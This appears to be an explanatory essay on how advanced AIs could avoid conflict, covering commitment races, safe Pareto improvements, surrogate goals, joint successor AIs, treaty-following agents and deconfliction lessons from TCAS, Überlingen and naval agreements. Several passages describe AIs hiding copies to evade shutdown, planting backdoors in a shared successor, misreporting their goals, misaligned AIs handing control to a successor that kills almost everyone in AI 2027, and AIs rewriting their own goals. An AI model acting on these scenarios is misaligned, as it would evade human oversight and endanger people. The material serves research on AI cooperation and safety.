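If A is first to lock in a demand for 60% and B sees this in time, B's best reply is to accept 40%, since war would leave it with 20%. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race in 2019. This rewards haste, so an AI may bind itself before considering whether the other side is doing the same or whether better kinds of commitment exist. Intelligence may not help much if the side that spends less time thinking gains the advantage.

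B gains by committing first only if A learns of the commitment and adapts to it. DiGiovanni points out that A, the slower AI, might therefore protect itself by refusing to learn of B's commitments until it is ready to make its own. B could do the same, and then neither would see the other's demand in time to avoid a clash.

#### Why not promise to back down?

A could more carefully commit to demanding 60% but accepting 40% if it verifies that B has also locked in 60%. If B reads this before choosing, it knows it can lock in 60% without risking war. B then gets 60%, whereas it would have settled for 40% if A's demand had been unconditional. If A promised to give way to any demand B locked in, B could demand 95%. Either AI can foresee this problem and leave out the promise. DiGiovanni observes that the ability to make conditional commitments does not by itself solve the problem, because an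 AI may reason that a rigid commitment is safer from exploitation.

### Improvements that leave the demands alone

The two sides might do better to keep their demands and change only what happens when the demands clash. For example, they could agree to simulate the war if bargaining fails and divide the resource according to the result. Like the earlier lottery for a throne, this keeps each side's chance of winning and avoids the destruction. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

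Such an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. (A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) Let **p** stand for the pair of programs that A and B would originally have used, and let *U*ᵢ(**p**) be the payoff to player *i* when those programs meet. A rule *f* that turns each pair of programs into a new pair is a safe Pareto improvement if

*U*ᵢ(*f*(**p**)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(**p**) for every player *i* and every possible **p**,

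and at least one player is strictly better off for some **p**. This is the definition that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use. The words "every possible **p**" are what make the improvement safe. The players don't have to know how they would have bargained, and they don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

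Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the formal idea for players who send representatives to bargain for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play the game as well as possible. The players may instead agree to restrict the representatives' options and change how the representatives value the outcomes.

Suppose each representative can hold out or yield, and war follows if both hold out. The players could replace the representatives' weapons with harmless ones and instruct the representatives to treat a harmless clash as just as bad as a war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way. Any representative that would have yielded still yields, and if both would have held out, they still do, but nobody gets hurt. The players benefit without having to predict which will happen.

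The argument assumes that representatives treat games with the same structure alike, and it compares the new instructions only with the default. Oesterheld later pointed out that a player might prefer a third option, such as telling its representative to hold out whatever happens, and it is unclear what would justify choosing the safe improvement instead.

### Surrogate goals

A single AI can try something similar by changing what it cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work that Oesterheld did there in 2016. The London group studies how to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought of a similar idea independently.

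Suppose B threatens to destroy one of A's data centres unless A hands over some territory. B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat, and A gives in to such threats 70% of the time. A then builds a successor that also cares about a worthless statue. The successor gives in just as often when B threatens the statue, even though B would lose only 9 units by destroying it.

B now does better by threatening the statue. It gets the territory just as often, and its average loss from carrying out threats falls from 3 to 2.7. When A's successor refuses, B destroys the statue, and A loses nothing that it originally valued. B might demand very slightly more because it loses less by carrying out its threats, but this effect shrinks as B's losses from the two kinds of threat get closer. If B suspects that the successor doesn't really care about the statue, A can widen the gap to compensate B for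 the risk.

DiGiovanni reports the view that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. An AI that adopts the surrogate goal first already cares about the statue when it decides how firmly to resist threats. If it makes that decision before adopting the goal, it knows that future threats will target something it doesn't yet value, so it may resist more. B would then have no reason to switch to threatening the statue.

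### Renegotiation programs

An AI that doesn't want to change its goals can wrap its bargaining program in a second program. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor. A's original program demands 50% of the influence over those values and never changes that demand. B's original program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device.

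A renegotiation program keeps the original demand and adds a fallback:

1. It checks whether the other side also has a renegotiation program. If not, it behaves exactly as the original program would.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two original programs met.
3. If they would clash, each side proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If the proposals match, both sides carry them out. If not, they do what the original programs would have done.

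In the example, A and B still demand 50% and 80%. When these demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They still struggle for power, but at least one of them may survive.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding these wrappers is a safe Pareto improvement, and then ask whether each side would want one. Suppose A is sure that B won't punish it for having a wrapper. If the two sides' proposals match, A does at least as well as before. If they don't, A gets what its original program would have got. So A never expects to lose by adding the wrapper, and the same argument applies to B.

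#### Which improvement?

The two sides might propose different fallbacks, and they would then have to bargain over which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this difficulty, which is called the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two AI assistants who must choose a time for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both get nothing. If each has locked in its own favourite time, A may propose the first time as a fallback while B proposes the second.

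Their partial solution is for each program to name a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule built into both programs picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. Each program can also adjust its set after reading the other's. Without this adjustment, A might include a modest fallback in case B is stubborn, and then end up with that fallback even if B would have accepted an outcome better for A.

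Under some assumptions about beliefs, this method guarantees each side at least what it would get from its least preferred efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for one side without being worse for the other. The first two meeting times are efficient, and each assistant gets 1 from the one it likes less, so both are guaranteed at least 1.

A can safely offer a fallback at this level because it gives B no more than B would have got by surrendering completely, so B has no reason to bargain harder to get it. If A offered something better, B might refuse A's preferred outcomes to make A fall back on that offer.

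The guarantee is much weaker when the sides can divide a resource in any way, because A's least favourite efficient outcome is then the one where B takes everything and A gets 0. In the example with two demands for 60%, war leaves each AI with 0.2, so a guarantee of at least 0 adds nothing. The guarantee becomes valuable when war is worse than surrender. If war would leave both sides at −1, for example, each is still sure to get at least 0. The method could therefore prevent mutual annihilation but might not prevent an ordinary war. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their assumptions can't support a stronger guarantee in general.

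### Would both sides want it beforehand?

An AI may refuse an improvement that would leave everyone better off afterwards. A might fear that B will bargain harder once B knows that A has a fallback. The proof of the guarantee assumes away this fear by supposing that neither side expects to be punished for offering a fallback. In a 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni concedes that the published program needs repair. As the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out, it offers the fallback to any opponent with the right kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining aggressively. A can probably fix the flaw by offering the fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder in response, but DiGiovanni has yet to confirm this formally.

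The no-punishment assumption is also doubtful for AIs that respond to broad categories of AI. B may demand more from every AI that accepts safe Pareto improvements, without examining A's whole program. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness as one reason an AI might opt out, just as a negotiator might refuse to discuss fallbacks to look tough.

Another weakness is that the proof assumes both sides choose their programs independently, whereas in a commitment race each may try to influence the other by going first. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but that this needs more checking. The proof also requires each side to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs it never encountered. That is harder than verifying a single promise, and may be impossible if the programs are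 large neural networks.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

The definition of a safe Pareto improvement holds the original strategies fixed. But an AI that expects a fallback may choose a more aggressive strategy in the first place, much as a driver with good insurance may take less care.

In the example with two demands for 60%, suppose an agreement to fight less destructively raises each side's payoff from a clash from 0.2 to 0.35. Locking in 60% is then worth 0.6 − 0.25*q* on average, and waiting is still worth 0.5 − 0.1*q*. Locking in is now better whenever *q* is below two thirds, up from one third. If A and B each put the other's chance of locking in at one half, they would both wait without the agreement and get 0.5 each. With it, both lock in and get 0.35. The agreement would leave neither side worse off if their strategies stayed fixed, but here it leaves both worse off because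 it changes the strategies they choose.

An AI, B, might therefore accept a fallback only if the demands of the other side, A, don't depend on whether B accepts. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires A to make the same demand it would have made if B had refused the fallback. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the same demand it would have made if it had known *in advance* that B would refuse. A can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose A demands 60% because it expects B to accept. A would keep that demand if B refused, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that B would refuse.

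Participation independence protects B if it accepts the arrangement, because accepting cannot raise A's demand. If B refuses, it is still exposed to a demand of 60%, with no fallback if their demands clash. Foreknowledge independence would protect B in both cases, but an AI would have to set its demands as if it did not expect its own safety measures to work. Researchers have not settled which condition AIs would insist on.

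DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but worries that earlier AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult people. The exception would have to be very narrow, since a misaligned AI could use a looser one as an excuse to rewrite its goals.

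## Merging goals or building a common successor

Every arrangement described so far leaves A and B as separate agents, each with its own reasons to cheat. They could instead jointly build a new AI that pursues a compromise between their goals, hand it everything they control, and shut themselves down. Leskelä traces this idea to posts the computer engineer Wei Dai wrote in 2009 and 2019. Dai (2008) had already described it in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI.

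Dai compared AIs to companies. Two companies that want to work together can trade, which takes effort to negotiate and enforce contracts. They can also merge, but then the owners have to keep watching managers whose interests differ from their own. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a manager with exactly the goals they agreed on. They would have to check it only once, while building it.

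The proposal has four steps:

1. A and B agree how much weight the successor will give to each side's goals.
2. They design and build it together, and each inspects the work.
3. Each transfers its resources to the successor.
4. The originals shut down, or accept controls that stop them from interfering.

In 2009 Dai conjectured that merging allows exactly the same agreements as reading each other's code. If so, merging removes the need for courts, but A and B still have to bargain over which of many possible compromises to choose.

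### A weighted sum of goals

Let *UA* and *UB* measure how well an outcome satisfies A and B. Dai's successor would choose the plan with the highest average value of

*wA* × *UA* + *wB* × *UB*,

where the weights *wA* and *wB* add up to 1.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a compromise has to take this form under certain conditions. His theorem assumes that the individuals and a planner who chooses for them all maximise expected utility, and that the planner respects any preference the individuals share (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024). The planner's utility must then be a weighted average of theirs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that writers on AI often rely on this result, and that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs.

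We can see where the weights come from by plotting each possible plan as a point, with A's average payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The successor can also choose between two plans by lottery, so every point on the line between them is available, and the region of available points has no dents. We can therefore draw a straight line through any efficient point on the region's upper right edge without cutting into the region. The slope of that line gives the weights.

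The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that giving player 1 all the weight is also efficient, though no rival would accept it. Each side will insist on at least what it could get without a deal. In the earlier dispute, where war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, the successor would have to give A at least 0.5 and B at least 0.25. "Equal weights" has no meaning until the two sides agree on a unit, because multiplying all of A's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much.

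Adjusting the weights on two AIs' goals can't always produce a merger both will accept. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another that wants the same for staples. Suppose a joint effort would succeed with probability 0.80 for paperclips and 0.79 for staples. With equal weights, the successor always makes paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to merge. Changing the weights until the two goals tie doesn't help, because the successor then has no reason to prefer a fair coin toss to either goal.

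A coin toss would give each AI about a 40% chance of success. Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge into a system that is irrational under standard decision theory. They may not need such a system if they can bind the successor to toss a coin once and then pursue the winner's goal. The toss would have to come after the AIs hand over their resources, because an AI that had already lost would have a strong reason to keep its own.

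### When the two sides make different predictions

A and B may also disagree about facts. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Each attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility to its owner, and the contents of the safe are worth 3. Separately, each AI would try its own combination, because it expects 2.7 units from the attempt, more than the dollar is worth. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from an attempt, so it would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

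Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that an efficient successor should use each party's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that party, and should shift weight over time towards the party whose predictions come true.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. An efficient plan maximises half of A's expected payoff, by A's beliefs, plus half of B's, by B's beliefs. Whatever the successor does after the event counts towards A's expectation with a probability of 0.9 and towards B's with a probability of 0.3. If the event happens, the weights are therefore

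A: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15,

a ratio of 3 to 1. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7 in B's favour.

Both sides like this arrangement in advance. A thinks it will probably get 75% of the weight, with a small chance of getting 12.5%, so it expects about 69% on average. B, by its own beliefs, also expects about 69%. In effect, they have bet influence over the successor.

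Critch and Russell show that a robot using fixed weights misses this opportunity. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27. Splitting the cake gives each only 20, and every fixed pair of weights leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant, as in Harsanyi's formula.

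The shifts can become extreme. After three independent events like the one above, A outweighs B by 27 to 1. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its influence. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract helps only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled. In a complete merger, the losing party can't back out because it no longer exists separately.

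The result also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If B has seen evidence that A hasn't, A should take B's opinion into account before betting against it. Critch suggests that A might give up some weight in exchange for what B knows. Two superintelligences that shared all their evidence might have little left to bet on, but one that withheld some could use it to win control of the successor.

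### Misreported goals and goals that nobody can write down

A successor that serves the goals its makers report gives them a reason to lie. Suppose A and B are dividing energy and territory, and each spreads 100 points between the two to show how much it values them. A truly values energy at 60 and territory at 40, while B values them at 70 and 30. A successor that weights their reports equally gives energy to B and territory to A, so A gets 40 points and B gets 70. If A knows B's figures, it can report 71 for energy and 29 for territory. The successor then gives energy to A, who values it at 60, and territory to B, who values it at 30, so A gains 20 points from the lie and B loses 40.

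A side can also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Critch ranked honest reporting as the second hardest of six open problems for jointly owned AI. Inspection would help if a side's goals were readable in its code. But that side could first build a negotiator that really has the exaggerated goals, and an inspector would then find nothing false in the negotiator's report.

The AIs' goals may not be possible to read. Leskelä associates merging with transparent agents whose goals fit into a compact formula, but modern training produces large networks that contain no such formula. Critch notes that people find it notoriously hard to state their own goals to a machine, so the machine would have to learn them from behaviour. Two AIs could try to train a successor on examples of what each prefers, but those examples would not determine what it should do in situations that neither had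 faced. A superintelligence might be better at describing its own goals, but its rival would still have to decide whether to believe the description.

A and B can avoid part of this problem by writing a treaty and building a successor to enforce it. The successor would need information about which resources belong to whom and which acts are forbidden, but not about everything either side values.

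### Who guards the handover

Dai thought checking a new AI as it is built would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. Building it jointly lets both sides choose the random starting numbers and watch the training, which blocks some of the hidden backdoors described earlier. But both sides still have to understand the finished system well enough to trust it with everything.

The transfer looks dangerous for whichever side goes first. In Dai's 2009 version, the successor is designed to reduce this danger. If only one side hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as that side would have. It carries out the compromise only after both have transferred. The side that goes first then loses little, provided the successor can tell whether the other has kept something back.

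AI 2027, a fictional scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in 2025, argues for a gradual handover to a common successor because cheating becomes less attractive with each step. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 data centres each and replace their old systems at the same pace. If A breaks the deal when 30 of its centres run the successor, it has 70 left and must fight those 30 as well as B's 100. Either side could hide some data centres, but the successor would have a duty to find them, even on the territory of the side that hid them.

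An unequal start makes the early stages riskier. If A has 300 centres and B has 100, A still outnumbers its opponents by 210 to 190 when the replacement is 30% complete. A loses its majority only after a third of its centres have changed over. But A's advantage was larger before the handover began, so the process doesn't create the danger.

The argument reverses if the successor has a hidden backdoor that makes it obey A. After 30% of an equal handover, A would then control its own 100 centres and 30 of B's, while B would have 70. The gradual schedule protects B only if the inspection was good enough to find such a backdoor.

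Shutting down the originals is hard to verify because a copy of an AI takes up little space. B could store one on a few hidden drives, where it would be inactive until someone ran it. The successor would have to keep searching for such copies and stay ahead of any that were restarted.

### The joint successor in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, has two endings, and both include a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. In one, superintelligences that don't share their developers' goals guide the United States and China through an arms race. In 2029 the AIs propose Consensus-1 as a successor that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Monitors watch America replace all the chips that run its old AI, and China does the same. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two old AIs' own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

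In AI 2027's other ending, the American AI appears loyal to its developers and the Chinese one is not. The two AIs make a treaty dividing the resources of space, and the American side gets most of them because it is stronger. Consensus-1's first duty is to enforce this treaty, regardless of later orders or retraining. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. They don't have to find every old chip. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other country.

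A sequel, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives more attention to the practical difficulties. In it, three AIs agree to split space 50–25–25, but making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the countries that signed the treaty keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power switched off. They gradually restart data centres once inspectors have devices to check what the servers are doing and the first special chips arrive. Even afterwards, the AIs are not entirely sure that they built the agreement correctly into Consensus-1's goals.

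The sequel's author tried two other endings and ran into problems with both, but acknowledges taking the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and says a lack of imagination may explain the similarity. The two stories are not independent forecasts. They help show what a handover would involve, but it succeeds in them because the writers chose that outcome. *AI 2027* says that designing such a successor is impossible today, but expects it to be easy once researchers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose.

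In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the American and Chinese AIs would make the deal, because the American AI is much stronger and because an AI might fear that even its direct successor would not share its goals. The second reason applies to any merger, since an AI that can't reliably pass on its own goals can't reliably pass on a compromise either.

### Treaties that AI agents refuse to break

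Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argues that if people can shut down or change an AI and its successors, that AI probably can't merge with one that lacks the same controls. The second AI would be giving its resources to a system that the first AI's developers could switch off.

A legal proposal called *Treaty-Following AI* would require much less than merging goals or building a common successor. States would keep their own AI agents, which would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. For example, an agent might run a country's supply lines or cyber defences but refuse an order to attack a network that the treaty protects. The proposal adapts earlier work on AI agents that obey domestic law.

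The proposal responds to a problem with agents that are loyal to their state but not bound by law. Officials who receive an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, but these checks don't apply to such an agent. It might even break the treaty without an order if doing so helped its state. Other governments could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so even an honest state would struggle to show that it could keep its word. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

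If agents enforce the treaty on themselves, inspectors may need less access to a state's secrets. A weaker state could also rely on a promise to share the benefits of AI even after a stronger state had pulled far ahead. But someone must decide what the treaty means in cases its drafters did not foresee. Under the proposal, the agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or a special tribunal could decide.

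The parties remain separate, and each still has reasons to cheat. A state could retrain its agents or give the forbidden work to an AI outside the scheme, and its rival would need to detect this. But a state that discovers cheating still has its own forces and AI, whereas a party to a failed merger may have nothing left to fight with.

### What remains after a complete merger

In 2008 Dai suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation. But Dai thought the process might stop at two groups if AIs merged by rewriting their own goals under the supervision of a trusted third party, because no third party would remain to supervise the last merger. The two groups would not need a supervisor if they could safely build a common successor instead.

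If A and B survive under a shared enforcer, whether the result counts as a single AI depends on how much independence they keep. A complete merger would avoid a war by agreement, but the result would clearly be a single AI.

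## Avoiding accidental clashes: messages, right of way and shared records

Superintelligences that do not merge will keep working in the same places, and they may harm each other by accident. One might move a satellite into the path of one of the other's, or test a rocket that the other mistakes for an attack. Both want to avoid such accidents, so neither is tempted to cheat on deconfliction, the work of preventing them. But they still have to choose compatible actions while deciding separately and exchanging messages that may be late, lost or wrong.

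### How two aircraft decide which one climbs

Suppose two aircraft are about to collide, and each can climb or descend. They are safe if one climbs and the other descends, and neither crew minds which. If both choose at random, they go the same way half the time. A right-of-way rule can prevent this without messages. For example, when two aircraft converge at the same height, the one with the other on its right gives way. But the crews have to see each other and judge each other's course in time, which is hard at night and at high speed.

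Airliners therefore carry an automatic system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works independently of air traffic controllers. According to a booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS contacts nearby aircraft by radio and divides the distance to each one by the speed at which it is approaching, to estimate the time left before they meet. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds left. When the time gets too short, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", which instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. This typically happens 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic.

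If both aircraft have the full version of TCAS, their systems coordinate as follows:

1. Before choosing a direction, each system checks whether it has received a message from the other. If it has, it normally chooses the opposite direction.
2. If it has received nothing, it calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more vertical distance, with a preference for paths that don't cross.
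3. It sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. An aircraft that is going to climb restricts the other to descending. It repeats the message every second until the advisory ends.
4. If both systems choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. (The address is a unique number that identifies the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers radio queries.)

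One system usually detects the danger slightly before the other, so the tie-break is seldom needed. Without it, though, two identical systems with the same information could keep making the same choice. Two copies of one AI model would have the same problem and would also need something that differed between them, such as a serial number.

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS prevents more than nine in ten of the near collisions that would otherwise happen, although it causes a few new ones. It does not protect against aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on pilots following its instructions.

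### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
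|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | A controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
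| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed their first advisories.

The two TCAS systems had agreed on compatible manoeuvres, but a controller who didn't know about their advisories gave one crew the opposite order. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the direct telephone lines. One passage in the Tupolev crew's manual gave priority to controllers, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

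TCAS could have swapped the two instructions when the Tupolev kept descending, but only under strict conditions. One was a gap of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the aircraft were descending close together. In a later simulation, a change that engineers had already designed before the collision told the Boeing to climb in time. The standard for a version that was better at reversing instructions was approved in 2008.

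A British regulation, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL warns that controllers may not know about an advisory until the pilot reports it. It also points out that ignoring an advisory can leave the other aircraft worse protected than if the first had carried no TCAS. This is because the other aircraft's system still restricts its own choices, even though the first aircraft isn't following its advisory.

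Pilots still often fail to follow TCAS advisories. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from a year of European radar data. For the kinds of advisory with the lowest compliance, pilots responded correctly only about a third of the time. That figure partly reflects how responses were scored, since one of the two methods made no allowance for the seconds a pilot needs to react. Correct responses increased the distance between aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it.

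AIs that tell each other their intentions would have the same weakness if their owners could overrule them. If A announces that it will keep its satellite in place and a human operator then moves it, B may be in more danger than if A had announced nothing. People have good reasons to keep the power to overrule an AI, so the system would need a way to alert B immediately when someone uses that power.

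### Rules between rival navies

Armed forces can also agree on ways to avoid accidents while remaining rivals. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships often harassed each other at close range. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for such encounters and a procedure for complaints.

Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, identify three motives for the agreement. The most important was probably the fear on both sides that an incident could grow into a wider war. By then, both also had many spy ships and aircraft that the other could harass, and relations between the two countries were improving. A Soviet interpreter privately mentioned another worry: some young captains lacked the maturity or skill to handle a ship so close to the Americans.

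The agreement outlasted the improvement in relations. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), one reason is that naval officers managed it rather than career diplomats. They also met every year to review complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Americans nearly postponed the 1980 meeting. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan, and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of several violations around one American ship that April. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish social events.

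The meetings changed behaviour on both sides. The US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that patterns of harassment stopped when the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that the two navies were still meeting almost fifty years after the signing.

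Similar rules have worked less well between the United States and China. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their 1998 agreement adopted many provisions of the 1972 one, including annual consultations. Redden and Saunders call it vaguer, but they argue that together with other maritime rules it was clear enough to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. They think the problem was that China sometimes chose not to comply, as it regarded American surveillance near its coast as hostile and used the risk of an accident to discourage it. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the Chinese pilot died.

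Rules for preventing accidents can therefore work between enemies, but only while both sides want to avoid accidents. A superintelligence that expected its rival to back away first might use near misses as a bargaining tool. The two would then be playing chicken, and better communication would not be enough to prevent a clash.

### Messages that may never arrive

Some guarantees are impossible even when both sides want to coordinate. Greater intelligence does not remove these limits, because the proofs depend on which messages participants can send and what they can learn from them. How much the limits matter in practice varies widely.

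In the coordinated-attack problem, two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but if one attacks alone, its army is destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose that neither attacks if no message arrives. No plan can ever lead to a joint attack without also risking an attack by one general alone:

1. Suppose there is such a plan. Among all the cases in which both generals attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
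2. Call the sender of the last delivered message A and the recipient B. A receives nothing afterwards, so A can't tell whether that message arrived.
3. If the enemy had captured that messenger and all later ones, A would therefore still have attacked.
4. The plan never lets A attack alone, so B would have attacked too. But then both attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts step 1.

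The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds only one more level, so no finite number is enough. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in the 1980s that perfectly coordinated action requires common knowledge, and that nobody can create it over a channel that may lose messages.

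In practice, near-certainty is usually enough. Suppose each message is independently lost with probability 0.1. A sends ten copies and attacks, and B attacks if at least one copy arrives. All ten are lost with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion attempts. If a joint attack is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, A should attack unless attacking alone is worth about −10 billion or less.

Using independent routes matters much more than sending more copies. If there is a 1% chance that the enemy has closed the only road, the chance that all ten messengers fail is at least 1%. Two AIs would do better to send copies by different routes, such as radio, cable and satellite, than to send thousands by one route.

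They can also choose rules under which a lost message does little harm. If A may enter a region of space only after B grants permission, a lost reply delays A but doesn't cause a collision. Rules agreed in advance also help when there is no time to talk. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back, however intelligent the AIs are. If they had to react within a few milliseconds, they would need a right-of-way rule they could apply without waiting for an answer.

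### Participants who tell different stories

With three or more AIs, one of them may send different messages to different recipients. Suppose A, B and C keep a record of rocket tests so that none of them mistakes a test for an attack. A announces whether it will launch a rocket today, and B and C compare what they heard. If B and C are honest, they should record the same announcement. If A is honest too, they should record what A announced.

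If any one of the three may be dishonest, no procedure can guarantee this with ordinary messages. Consider what B hears in two cases:

- A is honest and announces a launch to both. C lies to B, claiming that A announced no launch.
- A is dishonest. It announces a launch to B but no launch to C, and C truthfully passes this on to B.

B hears the same thing in both cases, so if it has to record a launch in the first, it also records one in the second. But in the second case, C can't rule out that A is honest and B is lying, so by the same reasoning C records no launch. B and C are both honest, yet their records differ. More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep behaving exactly as an honest participant with different information would.

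Computer scientists call this task Byzantine agreement. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that it requires more than three times as many participants as traitors. The argument that three participants cannot cope with one traitor extends to larger groups. If six could cope with two traitors, three could cope with one by each playing the part of two participants.

With four participants, the honest ones can keep matching records even if one is a traitor. A announces something to B, C and D, who tell one another what they heard and each record the majority version. If A is honest, each honest recipient has at least two correct versions out of three, so it records the correct one. If A is the traitor, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three versions and record the same result.

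Digital signatures stop C from lying about what A announced. If A signs two conflicting announcements, B and C can compare them and expose A. The honest participants can then agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If delays have no known limit, the old threshold applies even with signatures, because nobody can tell a silent traitor from an honest participant with a slow connection.

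For a few superintelligences with reliable links, the threshold would therefore matter little unless one of them could forge the others' signatures. Where it does apply, they would have to count possible traitors with the risk in mind that copies of one AI might all turn dishonest together. A group that relied on ten such copies for its honest majority could lose that majority all at once.

If each entry in a shared record also contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so nobody can do it unnoticed. Such a record can show that A announced a test an hour before the launch, but not that the rocket was unarmed.

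### Exchanging things at the same moment

A and B might also want to swap lists of where their submarines are, so that they don't collide. Each prefers swapping to not swapping, but would most like to get the other's list while keeping its own secret. An exchange is strictly fair if it always ends with either both sides getting what they were promised or neither getting it.

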